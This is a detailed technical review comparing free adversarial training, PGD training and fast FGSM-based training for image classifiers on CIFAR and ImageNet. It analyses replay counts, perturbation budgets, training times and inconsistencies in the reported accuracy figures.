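The free-trained networks did almost as well on the CIFAR sets as in 2019. The PGD-trained network did far better on CIFAR-10 than in 2019 and led free training by 8 points, because Li and colleagues had stopped its training early. PGD-trained networks tend to lose robustness on test images late in training, which researchers call robust overfitting, and early stopping keeps the network from before the decline. It didn't help free training, which reached its best result only at the end of the run. The 2019 comparison used the original network of Mądry and colleagues,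 a weaker baseline than PGD training could provide. Early stopping also shortens the PGD run, which partly explains why free training was under three times as fast here rather than seven.

On Tiny ImageNet, free training's clean accuracy was 10.6 points lower than PGD training's, and its robust accuracy was 7.3 points lower. Both accuracies also fell on CIFAR when m was too high, so a smaller m might have worked better on Tiny ImageNet, but Li and colleagues kept m at 8 throughout.

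*Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) again used m = 8 for 25 epochs, but on a much smaller network, a PreAct ResNet-18. *SORA* (2026) still takes m = 8 as the recommended value but trains for only 10 epochs, whereas Free-8 made about 26 passes through the data in 2019. If a large m is harmful because it leaves too few passes through the data, the best m for such a short run is probably lower than 8. None of these comparisons varied m to test this.

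Shafahi and colleagues changed the network once themselves. To match the set-up of a rival fast method, YOPO, they trained a WideResNet 34-10 with m = 10 and 256 images per minibatch. According to the NeurIPS reply, its accuracy against PGD-20 was 48.03%, higher than that of any network in their CIFAR-10 table, including Free-8 at 46.82%. They attributed the gain to the wider network and the larger minibatch. A replay count above the 2019 peak can thus work well in another set-up, but without a run at m = 8 we can't tell whether the peak itself had moved.

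### Classes, minibatch size and the best m

The best value on ImageNet was m = 4. Shafahi and colleagues suggested that the best m depends on the number of classes divided by the minibatch size. When this ratio is large, each minibatch is missing many classes, and replaying it m times makes the network go m updates without examples of them, which brings back the worry about forgetting.

A minibatch of b images drawn at random from C equally common classes has a chance of about (1 − 1/C)^b of missing a particular class.

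| Dataset | Classes | Minibatch size | Chance that a given class is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 128 | about 1 in 700,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 128 | 28% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 128 | 53% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 256 | 77% |

On ImageNet a given class therefore appears in fewer than one minibatch in four. With m = 8 the network makes an average of about 35 updates between minibatches that contain the class. On CIFAR-10 practically every minibatch contains every class, so forgetting whole classes can't explain why m = 10 did worse than m = 8. The smaller number of passes through the data is a more likely cause. The poor result on Tiny ImageNet fits the pattern, if Li and colleagues used minibatches of 128 there too.

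To test the idea, Shafahi and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 networks with m = 8 and minibatches of 16, 32, 64 and 128 images, scaling the learning rate in proportion. Larger minibatches gave better robustness and better clean accuracy, as they had guessed. A minibatch of 16 has no images of a given CIFAR-100 class 85% of the time, so the effect should have been strong. The experiment doesn't prove that forgetting was the cause, though, because a larger minibatch also makes the gradients less noisy.

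### Setting m too low or too high

A reviewer asked how to tune m, given how strongly it affects both natural and robust accuracy. The NeurIPS reply suggested trying a few widely spaced values, training each for a few epochs from a pre-trained network. Such short trials may favour large values, because the harm from having fewer fresh minibatches has little time to appear. Full runs are feasible anyway, since the four free CIFAR-10 runs took 3,186 minutes in total, compared with 5,418 for one 7-step PGD run.

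When m is too low, the network does well on clean images but poorly against PGD. On CIFAR-10, Free-2 reached 91.45% accuracy on clean images and 33.20% against PGD. Someone who looks only at clean accuracy, or tests only with FGSM, could miss the problem. Raising m from there lowers clean accuracy somewhat but improves robustness by more.

When m is too high, lowering it improves both clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR, raising m just past the peak reduced clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points and robust accuracy by less than one. With hundreds of classes, small minibatches or a short schedule, m will probably become too high at a lower value, so it is better to start the search at 4 than at 8.

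## The ImageNet results of 2019

On CIFAR, free training saves a few days on one GPU. On ImageNet, it made adversarial training feasible for researchers without large GPU clusters. Kannan and colleagues had used 53 GPUs and Xie and colleagues 128, whereas Shafahi and colleagues trained each network in about two days on one workstation with four P100 GPUs.

"Adversarial Training for Free!" trained ResNet-50s, which are standard 50-layer networks, with 256 images per minibatch. All its attacks were non-targeted. It tested each network using PGD with a step size of 1, at the same perturbation budget used in training.

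Their main budget was ε = 2, much smaller than the 16 of the earlier work but large enough for non-targeted attacks to defeat an ordinary network. Under PGD-50, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified only 26 of the 50,000 validation images correctly. Shafahi and colleagues noted that other researchers had broken three published ImageNet defences at ε = 2 in 2018. Those defences transformed, denoised or randomly altered each image before classifying it, and the attacks reduced their accuracy to below 1%.

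### Replay count at ε = 2

| Training at ε = 2 | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.04% | 0.17% | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Free-2 | 71.21% | 37.01% | 36.34% | 36.25% |
| Free-4 | 64.45% | 43.52% | 43.39% | 43.40% |
| Free-6 | 60.64% | 42.00% | 41.90% | 41.89% |
| Free-8 | 58.12% | 40.04% | 40.01% | 40.00% |

Going from 2 replays to 4 raised robust accuracy by 7.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 6.8 points. Free-6 was worse than Free-4 by 1.5 points against PGD-100 and by 3.8 points on clean images, and Free-8 was worse still on both. Robust accuracy peaked at 4 replays, half the best number on CIFAR, which would make sense if replay hurts more when each minibatch is missing most of the classes. With 8 replays, the network also goes through the training set only about 11 times.

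Even with the best setting, Free-4, clean accuracy was 11.6 percentage points lower than with ordinary training, and the model misclassified more than a third of the unmodified images.

The difference between Free-4 and Free-6 is about 760 validation images, too many to be explained by the choice of test images. The variation between repeated ImageNet runs is less clear, because Shafahi and colleagues gave only one figure for each setting.

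Longer PGD attacks barely changed the accuracy. At ε = 2 with a step size of 1, PGD can move a pixel from one edge of the budget to the other in four steps, so even 10 steps are more than enough to cross it. Free-4 got six more images right against PGD-100 than against PGD-50. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that trying more steps was pointless. That is reasonable for PGD, but the ImageNet tables contain no other attack. If AutoAttack lowered accuracy by as much as it did on CIFAR-10, the 43.4% would be nearly 5 points too high.

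### Why the headline figure varies

Shafahi and colleagues gave three different figures for their ImageNet accuracy against PGD. In the abstract, they claimed 40% after two days of training. They claimed 43% in the results section and 36% on their project page.

Only Free-4 matches the 43%. The 40% is probably a rounded lower bound for several settings, since they wrote of the table above that m = 4, 6 and 8 all gave over 40%. Free-8 reached 39.996% against PGD-100, two images short of 40%. The 36% is harder to place, since it matches both Free-2 at ε = 2 and a ResNet-152 that they trained at ε = 4, which would have taken about five days, not the two that the page advertises. The page is dated March 2019, a month before the first version of the paper, so the 36% may come from an earlier run.

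Shafahi and colleagues left the perturbation budget ε out of the abstract. This omission matters more than the choice between 40% and 43%, because the same method with the same ResNet-50 reaches only 32% robust accuracy at ε = 4.

### Budgets from 2 to 7

Shafahi and colleagues repeated the experiment for budgets up to ε = 7. Free training beat ordinary training at every budget, and m = 4 was the best replay count. Ordinary training is a very weak baseline, since its accuracy under attack is already near zero at ε = 2. Each result comes from a separate network, trained and tested at the same ε, so the sweep doesn't show how a network trained at ε = 2 would perform against an attack at ε = 4.

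With m = 4, doubling the perturbation budget from ε = 2 to ε = 4 lowered robust accuracy against PGD-100 from 43.4% to 31.8% and clean accuracy from 64.4% to 60.2%. Shafahi and colleagues said that robustness to large budgets is hard to achieve on ImageNet and pointed to the limited success of PGD training in the work of Kannan and colleagues. But that work used targeted attacks at ε = 16. Shafahi and colleagues trained their own PGD network on ImageNet only at ε = 4, so at larger budgets there is no way to separate the difficulty of ImageNet from the weaknesses of free training.

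The fixed step size also makes short attacks less reliable as ε grows. Crossing the whole budget takes 8 steps at ε = 4 but 14 at ε = 7, more than the 10 steps in PGD-10. Free-4's accuracy under PGD-10 and PGD-100 differed by 0.1 points at ε = 2 and 1.0 at ε = 4.

### The comparison with 2-step PGD training

Shafahi and colleagues made one direct comparison with PGD training on ImageNet, at ε = 4. The PGD run used two steps of size 2 and otherwise the same settings as free training. They left out label smoothing (training on slightly softened labels) and other common tricks for improving robustness, so that neither method would benefit from them. The table also includes two larger networks trained with Free-4. The minutes for those two are calculated from the paper's statement that they took roughly 1.7 and 2.4 times as long as the ResNet-50.

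| Network and training at ε = 4 | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | PGD-100 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Free-4 | 60.21% | 32.77% | 31.88% | 31.82% | 3,016 |
| ResNet-101, Free-4 | 63.34% | 35.39% | 34.40% | 34.33% | about 5,100 |
| ResNet-152, Free-4 | 64.45% | 36.99% | 36.04% | 35.99% | about 7,200 |
| ResNet-50, 2-step PGD | 64.13% | 37.17% | 36.35% | 36.32% | 10,435 |

With the same ResNet-50, PGD training was 4.5 points more accurate than free training against PGD-100 and 3.9 points more accurate on clean images. It took 3.46 times as long, a little over a week instead of two days. The number of passes alone would make it three times as long. Image loading may explain some of the additional time, because free training loads a new minibatch only once every four updates.

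Shafahi and colleagues called the PGD results only slightly better. That seems to understate the gap, since 4.5 points is more than they gained by tripling the depth of the network. The PGD baseline was also about as weak as PGD training gets. Its two steps of size 2 can just bring an unchanged pixel to the edge of the budget if both go the same way. More steps might have widened the gap, but they would have taken more compute.

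On CIFAR-100, by contrast, Free-8 had beaten 2-step PGD training by 9 points. The perturbation budget there was twice as large, so two steps approximate the worst case less well. Replay also seems to hurt more on ImageNet, and free training's losses there on both clean and robust accuracy are consistent with a shortage of fresh minibatches.

The comparison lacks a PGD run limited to the same 3,016 minutes, which would be about 26 epochs of 2-step training if the full run lasted the usual 90. Without one, we can't tell whether the free ResNet-50 was worse because of the method or because it was trained with less computation.

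### Making up the difference with a larger network

Shafahi and colleagues argued that the gap shrinks to less than half a point if free training uses a ResNet-152. The free-trained ResNet-152 was 0.3 points behind the PGD-trained ResNet-50 against PGD-100 and 0.3 points ahead on clean images.

But most of the saving disappears with the ResNet-152, which took about 7,200 minutes (five days) to train. The PGD-trained ResNet-50 took a little over seven days, so free training was 1.4 times as fast instead of 3.5 times, and saved 3,200 minutes instead of 7,400. The ResNet-101 is a middle option, with half the training time of the PGD run and 2 points less robust accuracy.

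A larger network also takes more compute every time it is used. The comparison gives extra layers only to the free-trained network, but PGD-trained networks improve with depth too. Xie and colleagues' ResNet-101 kept 35.8% accuracy against long targeted attacks, and their ResNet-152 kept 39.2%. A ResNet-152 trained with 2-step PGD would probably have restored PGD's lead, but training it on the four-GPU workstation would have taken about 17 days.

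The reported clean accuracy of the ResNet-152 at ε = 4 is 64.446%, the same to three decimal places as that of the ResNet-50 at ε = 2. This could be chance, since the value fits the trend from the smaller networks, or a copying error. The robust accuracies differ, so the conclusion about the gap doesn't depend on this figure.

### Why the earlier ImageNet results are not comparable

The free-trained ResNet-152 scored 36.0% and Xie and colleagues' ResNet-152 scored 39.2%, but against different attacks. Shafahi and colleagues used non-targeted attacks at ε = 4, while Xie and colleagues, like Kannan and colleagues before them, trained and tested against targeted attacks at ε = 16. The scores therefore don't show that free training nearly matched Xie and colleagues' run on 128 GPUs.

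These differences affect the scores in opposite ways. An attacker at ε = 16 can change each pixel four times as much as one at ε = 4, which makes defense harder, but targeted attacks are easier to resist. No formula converts one score into the other, so comparing the networks would require running the same attack on both.

The mismatch also affects the abstract's claim that free training can be "7 to 30 times faster" than other strong methods. The 7 matches the timing on CIFAR-10, and the 30 matches the count for Xie and colleagues' 30-step training. They chose 30 steps for ε = 16, and training for robustness at ε = 2 or 4 has no obvious need for so many. The only speed-up Shafahi and colleagues timed on ImageNet was 3.46 times, compared with 2-step training.

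Shafahi and colleagues never ran PGD training at ε = 2, the setting of their headline result, so the 2019 paper compares the 43.4% only with ordinary training. The result at ε = 4 suggests that PGD training would have done better. Training time doesn't depend on ε, so a 2-step PGD run would have taken about another week on the same workstation. Wong and colleagues reran free training on ImageNet in 2020, but to compare it with their own single-step method.

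### ImageNet robustness since 2019

Researchers now mostly compare ImageNet networks at ε = 4 under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues publish a collection of downloadable networks with RobustBench scores. The table shows the five most robust ImageNet networks in the collection, followed by its three ResNet-50s trained to resist attacks.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, ε = 4) |
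|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, with masked image modelling | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| Swin-L, modified after training | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L combined | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| ResNet-50 (2020) | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ResNet-50 (2019) | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| ResNet-50, fast single-step training | 55.62% | 26.24% |

Swin-L is a transformer, a network that uses attention to relate different parts of the image to one another. ConvNeXt-L is a convolutional network, like the ResNets, with a more modern design. Masked image modelling trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image.

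The newest networks in the collection date from 2024, and the full leaderboard has a few more networks, so 59.68% may not be the record. But Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L still count as leading networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) uses both as state-of-the-art examples in a comparison with human judgements.

Reznik and colleagues report robust accuracies of 62.3% and 60.1% for these two networks, higher than the RobustBench scores. They used a sample of 1,000 validation images, while the RobustBench instructions for ImageNet call for 5,000. With 1,000 images, chance alone can easily move a score by a point or two.

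Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L each have nearly 200 million weights, compared with 44.5 million in a ResNet-101. Both were trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs with 3-step PGD at ε = 4, using stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) than the ResNet-101 run described below. At four passes per update, this took 1,200 passes over the training set, compared with 92 for Free-4, which trained a far smaller network.

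The larger architecture accounts for only part of the progress. Reznik and colleagues also tested a ResNet-101 trained with 3-step PGD on a shorter schedule. Its accuracy against PGD-100 at ε = 4 was 46.5%, compared with 34.3% for the free-trained ResNet-101 of 2019. The newer figure comes from the small sample, but sampling error is much too small to explain a 12-point difference.

RobustBench's collection has no free-trained ImageNet network. The four networks that Reznik and colleagues tested lost between 1.6 and 4.3 points when the attack changed from PGD-100 to AutoAttack. If the free-trained ResNet-50 lost a similar amount, its 31.8% would fall to about 27% to 30%, close to the 2019 ResNet-50 in the table and well below the 2020 one.

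The attacks used for training still take few steps. One ConvNeXt-L in the collection, which starts with several small layers instead of the usual single layer that shrinks the image, reaches 57.70%. Its trainers used two attack steps, as Shafahi and colleagues did in their PGD run, but started from a strong pre-trained network and used heavy augmentation. With so few steps, reusing every gradient could cut the compute for training by at most a factor of three or four.

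## The 2020 comparison with fast single-step training

Free training cut the time needed for a robust ImageNet network to about two days on one workstation. Early in 2020, Wong and colleagues cut it to 12 hours, also with four GPUs, by training on FGSM, a one-step attack that most researchers had dismissed. On CIFAR-10 they reached 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes. In the abstract of their ICLR paper, they compared these times with free training's 50 hours on ImageNet and 10 hours on CIFAR-10. But the speedups also reflect a new learning-rate schedule, lower-precision arithmetic and, on CIFAR-10, a much smaller network. The paper has enough timings to separate most of these effects, and on CIFAR-10 the attack accounts for a small part of the speedup.

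### Why a random start might be enough

Each replay in free training takes one FGSM step of full size ε. Free training is therefore closely related to the FGSM training that had failed before, yet it produces models that are robust to PGD attacks. Wong and colleagues attributed this to free training starting each step from a leftover perturbation, whereas plain FGSM training starts from the clean image. They guessed that the starting perturbation only needed to be nonzero.

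Shafahi and colleagues had attributed the success of free training to the replays, which give every image several attack steps. If they were right, training with a single step from random noise should fail, as FGSM training always had. Wong and colleagues held that it should work, which would make replays unnecessary.

### The algorithm

Fast single-step training, as Wong and colleagues defined it, treats each minibatch like this:

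1. Change every pixel value by a fresh random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Run the changed images through the network and back to get the pixel gradient.
3. Move each pixel by α in the direction of its gradient's sign, and clip the total change to the budget.
4. Run the new images through the network and back to get the weight gradient, and update the weights.
5. Discard the perturbation and draw the next minibatch.

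Steps 1 to 3 in symbols are

$$\delta_0 \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon), \qquad \delta = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\left(\delta_0 + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_0, y)\right)\right)$$

The step size α is the only new setting, and "Fast is better than free" recommends 1.25ε, which is 10 at the usual CIFAR budget of ε = 8. If a pixel's gradient is negative and its perturbation starts at 3, the step moves the perturbation to −7, which is within the budget. If it starts at −5, the step would move it to −15, so clipping sets it to −8.

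### Four starting points on CIFAR-10

To test their guess, Wong and colleagues trained the same network with different starting perturbations, changing nothing else except the step size in some runs. The network was a PreAct ResNet-18, which has 18 layers and is far smaller than the WideResNet used in the 2019 experiments. Each run lasted 30 epochs with 128 images per minibatch and took about 12 minutes. They tested with PGD-50 and ten random restarts at ε = 8, and averaged the results over three runs.

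The third column below, calculated from the algorithm, gives the share of pixel values that end up exactly at the edge of the budget. The calculation assumes that the gradient's sign doesn't depend on the starting value and, for the leftover perturbation, that the sequence begins at zero, as in free training.

| Start | Step size α | Pixels at the edge | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
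| Zero | 8 | all | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Previous minibatch | 8 | about 67% | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8 | 50% | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10 | 62.5% | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16 | all | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The second row is the closest to free training. It still starts each perturbation from the previous minibatch's, but it drops the replays and the gradient recycling. The network still resists PGD, so neither is necessary for robustness at this budget. Starting from fresh noise instead did 1.6 points better against PGD, which fits the view that a perturbation made for other images is of no special use.

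A non-zero start is not enough by itself, since robust accuracy was zero again with a random start and a step of 16. Wong and colleagues tried every step size from 1 to 16 and found that robustness improved up to 10, while steps above 11 ended in catastrophic overfitting, so the recommended value is close to the point of failure. They attributed the failures to training images that never cover the middle of the perturbation budget. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead attributes the benefit of the random start to a smaller perturbation, for which FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate.

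The experiment shows that a non-zero start can make FGSM training work, but not that free training works for the same reason, because no run varied the starting point inside free training at m = 8. Researchers still describe the relation between the two methods differently. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) presents the random start as a simplification of free training, while *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) treats free training as a different mechanism from the single-step methods.

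The best row's clean accuracy has been published as both 83.81% and 86.06%. The higher figure comes from the code's README, which Ecosyste.ms' *Fast adversarial training using FGSM* reproduces. It is probably wrong, since Croce and Hein measured 83.34% on the fast-trained network they tested. The README figure makes fast training look slightly more accurate than the 2019 Free-8 network, when fast training was about 2 points less accurate.

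### Why the random start of 2017 had not worked

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* had already studied FGSM with a random step in 2017, but networks trained that way were still vulnerable to PGD attacks. Wong and colleagues found two differences between that method and their own. The older version moved every pixel up or down at random by exactly ε/2, so the noise never covered the rest of the allowed range. It then took a gradient step of only ε/2.

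They compared the combinations on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 77 in units of 1/255). Each figure is a mean and standard deviation over ten runs.

| Noise | Gradient step | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ±ε/2 | ε/2 | 34.58 ± 36.06% |
| ±ε/2 | ε | 26.53 ± 32.48% |
| Uniform over the budget | ε/2 | 72.92 ± 10.40% |
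| Uniform over the budget | ε | 86.21 ± 0.75% |

Most of the improvement came from uniform noise. A full step didn't help with the old noise, but with uniform noise it added 13 points and made the results far more repeatable. The spread in the first two rows is as large as the mean, so some of those runs must have produced fairly robust networks and others useless ones. Someone who tried the 2017 recipe once or twice could easily have misjudged one-step training in general.

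Wong and colleagues expected readers to doubt that training with such a weak attack could give real robustness, so they also measured robustness without using an attack. For a very small network, a solver can compute exactly how many test images have no adversarial example within the budget if the network is written as a set of linear equations with some whole-number variables. They trained two small MNIST networks at a budget of 0.3, one with 40-step PGD and one with FGSM. At a budget of 0.1, the solver verified 96.7% of test images for the PGD-trained network and 96.8% for the FGSM-trained one.

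This rules out gradient masking in that network at 0.1, a third of the perturbation budget used in training. The same calculation was too slow at 0.3 and on CIFAR or ImageNet networks. For those datasets, the evidence for fast training comes from attacks, as it does for free training.

### What the second pass costs

Fast training takes two forward-backward passes per weight update, twice as many as free training. Wong and colleagues acknowledged that an epoch of their fast method takes as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training.

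The comparison changes if one counts new images instead of updates. The counts below show what each method does with eight passes over a minibatch's worth of images.

| | Free-8 | Fast | 7-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Different minibatches | 1 | 4 | 1 |

For the same number of backward passes, fast training makes half as many updates as Free-8 and sees four times as much data. Free training's results at high replay counts suggest that it is limited by a shortage of fresh minibatches. If so, using a second backward pass for each update may be worthwhile, depending on how many epochs each method needs.

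### Six minutes on CIFAR-10

Wong and colleagues took two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition in training networks quickly and cheaply. One is a cyclic learning rate, which rises linearly from zero to a maximum λ over the first half of training and then falls linearly back to zero. This lets an ordinary CIFAR-10 network converge in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. For each method, they used the largest λ that didn't make the loss diverge, which was 0.2 for fast and PGD training but only 0.04 for free training.

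The other technique is mixed-precision arithmetic, which does many of the calculations with shorter, less precise numbers. It saves memory and runs faster on GPUs with circuits built for such numbers. Both techniques work with any kind of adversarial training and take only a few lines of code to add.

With these in place, they trained each method for various numbers of epochs to find the shortest run that reached 45% robust accuracy. For free training they used their own new implementation, as *SORA* records. They also timed the original free and PGD training code on their own GPU. The table restates their results in nominal epochs, so that every row uses the same unit of compute.

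| Training on CIFAR-10 | Trips through the data | Nominal epochs | Seconds per nominal epoch | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, new recipe | 15 | 30 | 12.7 | 6.34 |
| Free-8, new recipe | 10 | 80 | 13.1 | 17.44 |
| 7-step PGD, new recipe | 10 | 80 | 13.1 | 17.49 |
| Free-8, original code | about 26 | 205 | 197.8 | 674 |
| 7-step PGD, original code | 205 | 1,640 | 182.0 | 4,966 |

Under the same recipe, fast training was 2.75 times as fast as free training. Only this part of the speed-up is due to the attack, and nearly all of it comes from fast training needing 30 nominal epochs instead of 80.

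The six-minute run is 106 times as fast as the original free training code. Free training also gains the remaining factor of 39, so that part of the speedup doesn't come from FGSM. It splits into 2.6 from the shorter schedule and 15 from faster epochs. Much of the 15 comes from the network, since the original code trains a WideResNet and the new code trains a ResNet-18. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2022) timed free training on a ResNet-18 and on a WideResNet slightly shallower than the original code's, using the same type of GPU, and the WideResNet took seven times as long. That leaves a factor of about 2 for mixed precision and differences in software.

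PGD training took just over an hour partly because it used a smaller network. The README that Ecosyste.ms copied doesn't mention the smaller network and attributes the whole reduction, from about 3.5 days, to the schedule and precision.

PGD training gained the most from the new recipe. Its original run took seven times as long as free training's, but now the two finished within three seconds of each other. Both methods spend eight passes on each minibatch, and both needed to go through the data ten times. Free training made eight times as many weight updates along the way but got no closer to the target, so reusing the weight gradients did not improve robust accuracy in this test.

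Wong and colleagues attribute this to free training benefiting less from the cyclic schedule. Free training's low maximum learning rate may be part of the reason. Eight updates in a row on the same images push the weights in similar directions, so each update has to be small.

### The ceiling above 45%

How fast each method reaches a fixed score doesn't show what it could reach with more time. Wong and colleagues also trained the same small network with the new recipe on somewhat longer schedules, and those results are a better measure of quality.

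| Training on CIFAR-10, new recipe | Nominal epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, α = 10 | 60 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| Free-8 | 96 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.91 |
| 7-step PGD | 320 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Fast and free training were equally robust, but the fast-trained network was 5.4 points more accurate on clean images and took 42% less time to train. This is the best-controlled comparison in the paper, with one network, one kind of schedule and one attack.

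PGD training was 4.6 points more robust than fast training when both used the same improvements, which conflicts with the abstract's claim that FGSM with a random start is "as effective as PGD-based training". The claim does hold against the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which scored 45.80% against a weaker attack. The extra attack steps still improve robustness, but the better PGD run took over five times as long, so its result doesn't count against fast training when only 12 minutes are available.

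### ImageNet in 12 hours

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues trained ResNet-50s, the same architecture as in 2019, so network size doesn't affect the comparison. Their code is mostly a modified copy of the free training code. They reran free training with m = 4 on their own four-GPU machine and attacked all networks with PGD-50 and ten restarts.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hours |
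|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.14 |
| Free-4 | 2 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.20 |
| Fast | 4 | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.14 |
| Free-4 | 4 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.20 |

The free training rows also serve as a replication by another group. With one restart, the rerun scored 43.31% at ε = 2 and 31.22% at ε = 4, within 0.1 and 0.7 points, respectively, of what Shafahi and colleagues had reported against PGD-50. Ten restarts lowered those scores by less than 0.2 points.

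At ε = 2 the two methods were about equally robust, differing by 0.15 points, or 75 of the 50,000 validation images, but free training was 3.5 points more accurate on clean images. At ε = 4 free training was better on both, by 0.9 points of robust accuracy and 5 points of clean accuracy. The free-trained networks were therefore the better choice if training time didn't matter.

### Where the ImageNet speed-up comes from

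Fast training was 4.3 times as fast as free training in that table, but only the fast runs used mixed precision. When Wong and colleagues also used mixed precision for free training, it took 38.76 hours and the ratio fell to 3.2. Without mixed precision in either method, fast training took 14.59 hours and the ratio was 3.6.

The ImageNet recipe also did not apply weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) to the layers that normalize the network's internal signals. It used progressive resizing, which starts with small images in large minibatches and moves on to larger images in smaller ones. Training ran for six epochs on images resized to 160 pixels, six on images resized to 352 pixels, and three on entire images. An epoch took 20 minutes in the first phase, 53 in the second and 96 in the third.

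Progressive resizing saved little time in the mixed-precision run. A nominal epoch of free training with mixed precision took 25.28 minutes, so 15 epochs of fast training at free training's image size would have taken about 12.6 hours, only half an hour more than the actual run. The small images saved about three hours early in training, but the larger ones added most of that time back later. Without mixed precision, the same calculation gives a saving of 2.4 hours out of 17.

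The remaining difference is in nominal epochs, 30 for fast training and 92 for free training, a factor of 3.1. That reduction could come from the attack, the cyclic schedule, or both. On CIFAR-10, the researchers could separate these effects by giving every method the same schedule and tuning each one. ImageNet runs required too much compute for such a search, so they tried a simpler approach.

### Free training with the same recipe

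In an appendix, Wong and colleagues replaced the FGSM attack in their ImageNet recipe with free training and kept everything else the same. They used m = 3 at ε = 4 and tried step sizes of 4 and 5. One version ran for 15 nominal epochs. An epoch of fast training takes as much compute as two of these, so a second version ran for 30 to make the compute equal.

| Training at ε = 4 | Step size | Nominal epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
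|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-3, new recipe | 4 | 15 | 49.87% | 22.18% |
| Free-3, new recipe | 5 | 15 | 50.48% | 22.25% |
| Free-3, new recipe | 4 | 30 | 49.87% | 27.08% |
| Free-3, new recipe | 5 | 30 | 50.48% | 27.81% |
| Fast | 5 | 30 | 55.45% | 30.18% |
| Free-4, 2019 recipe | 4 | 92 | 60.42% | 31.08% |

At equal compute, fast training's robust accuracy was 2.4 to 3.1 points higher than free training's. This modest gap is the best available estimate of how much the attack itself contributed on ImageNet. The comparison also suggests that the new recipe did not suit free training, which needed its old, longer schedule to get past 30% robust accuracy.

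For each step size, the table lists the same clean accuracy, to two decimal places, for the 15-epoch and 30-epoch runs, although robust accuracy rose by 4.9 points with a step of 4 and by 5.6 with a step of 5. Doubling the length of a run is unlikely to leave clean accuracy unchanged in both cases, so one pair of figures is probably a copying error. Which pair is correct isn't clear from the table, so how far free training trailed on clean images at equal compute is uncertain.

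Wong and colleagues cautioned that they were not claiming free training is incompatible with the DAWNBench techniques, and thought that more epochs might recover its full performance or improve on it. They had not tried to tune the recipe for free training. They also used 3 replays, although 4 had worked best in 2019, and their table includes no run at ε = 2. On CIFAR-10, where they did tune the learning rate, free training needed a maximum five times lower than fast training did. A recipe built around fast training could well set the learning rate too high for free training on ImageNet too.

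### Equal compute on a longer schedule

Huang and colleagues later ran the ImageNet comparison that the 2020 paper lacked. They trained ResNet-50s at ε = 2 with fast training for 90 epochs and with Free-4 for 45 passes through the data, or 180 nominal epochs each. On two V100 GPUs, fast training took 115.0 hours and Free-4 took 108.3 hours.

| ResNet-50, ε = 2, 180 nominal epochs | Clean accuracy | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
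|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 67.83% | 45.56% | 43.58% |
| Free-4 | 65.81% | 43.34% | 40.80% |

Fast training was ahead on every measure, by 2.0 points on clean images and 2.8 under AutoAttack. The free-trained network had about twice as much training as the 2019 one but nearly the same robust accuracy against PGD-50, 43.34% compared with 43.39%. Fast training gained about 2 points over the 12-hour network of 2020. So fast training's lower clean accuracy in 2020 came at least partly from its short schedule, while free training seems to have been near its limit already.

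Fast training did not keep its lead in clean accuracy on a smaller network. On a ResNet-18, its accuracy was 2.2 points higher than free training's against PGD-50 but 3.5 points lower on clean images.

In Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, free training with a ResNet-18, m = 8 and ten epochs scored only 39.02% against PGD-50. Wong and colleagues had reached 45% with the same m and number of epochs and a very similar network. Huang and colleagues kept the 2019 settings apart from the number of epochs and picked the better of two learning-rate schedules, whereas Wong and colleagues had searched for the best maximum learning rate. The 6-point difference from tuning is larger than most gaps between methods in this literature.

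### What "better" covers

"Fast Is Better than Free" is right about training time. With the same schedule and precision, fast training reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in about a third of the time free training took. On ImageNet, it matched free training's robustness at ε = 2, also in about a third of the time. The abstract's speedups of about 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 4 times on ImageNet are accurate for elapsed time, but they compare fast training under a new recipe with free training under an old one.

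Wong and colleagues also described their method as taking no longer in practice than ordinary training, the claim that gave free training its name. Their tables include no ordinary training run with the new recipe, so the comparison relies on published times for other people's networks. The claim is also harder to support for free training once ordinary training gets faster. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) lists a Free-8 run on CIFAR-10 that took about 2.1 times as long as ordinary training, and points out that replay often requires many more training steps. A single step of free training still takes less computation than one of fast training, but that matters less when a run needs many more steps.

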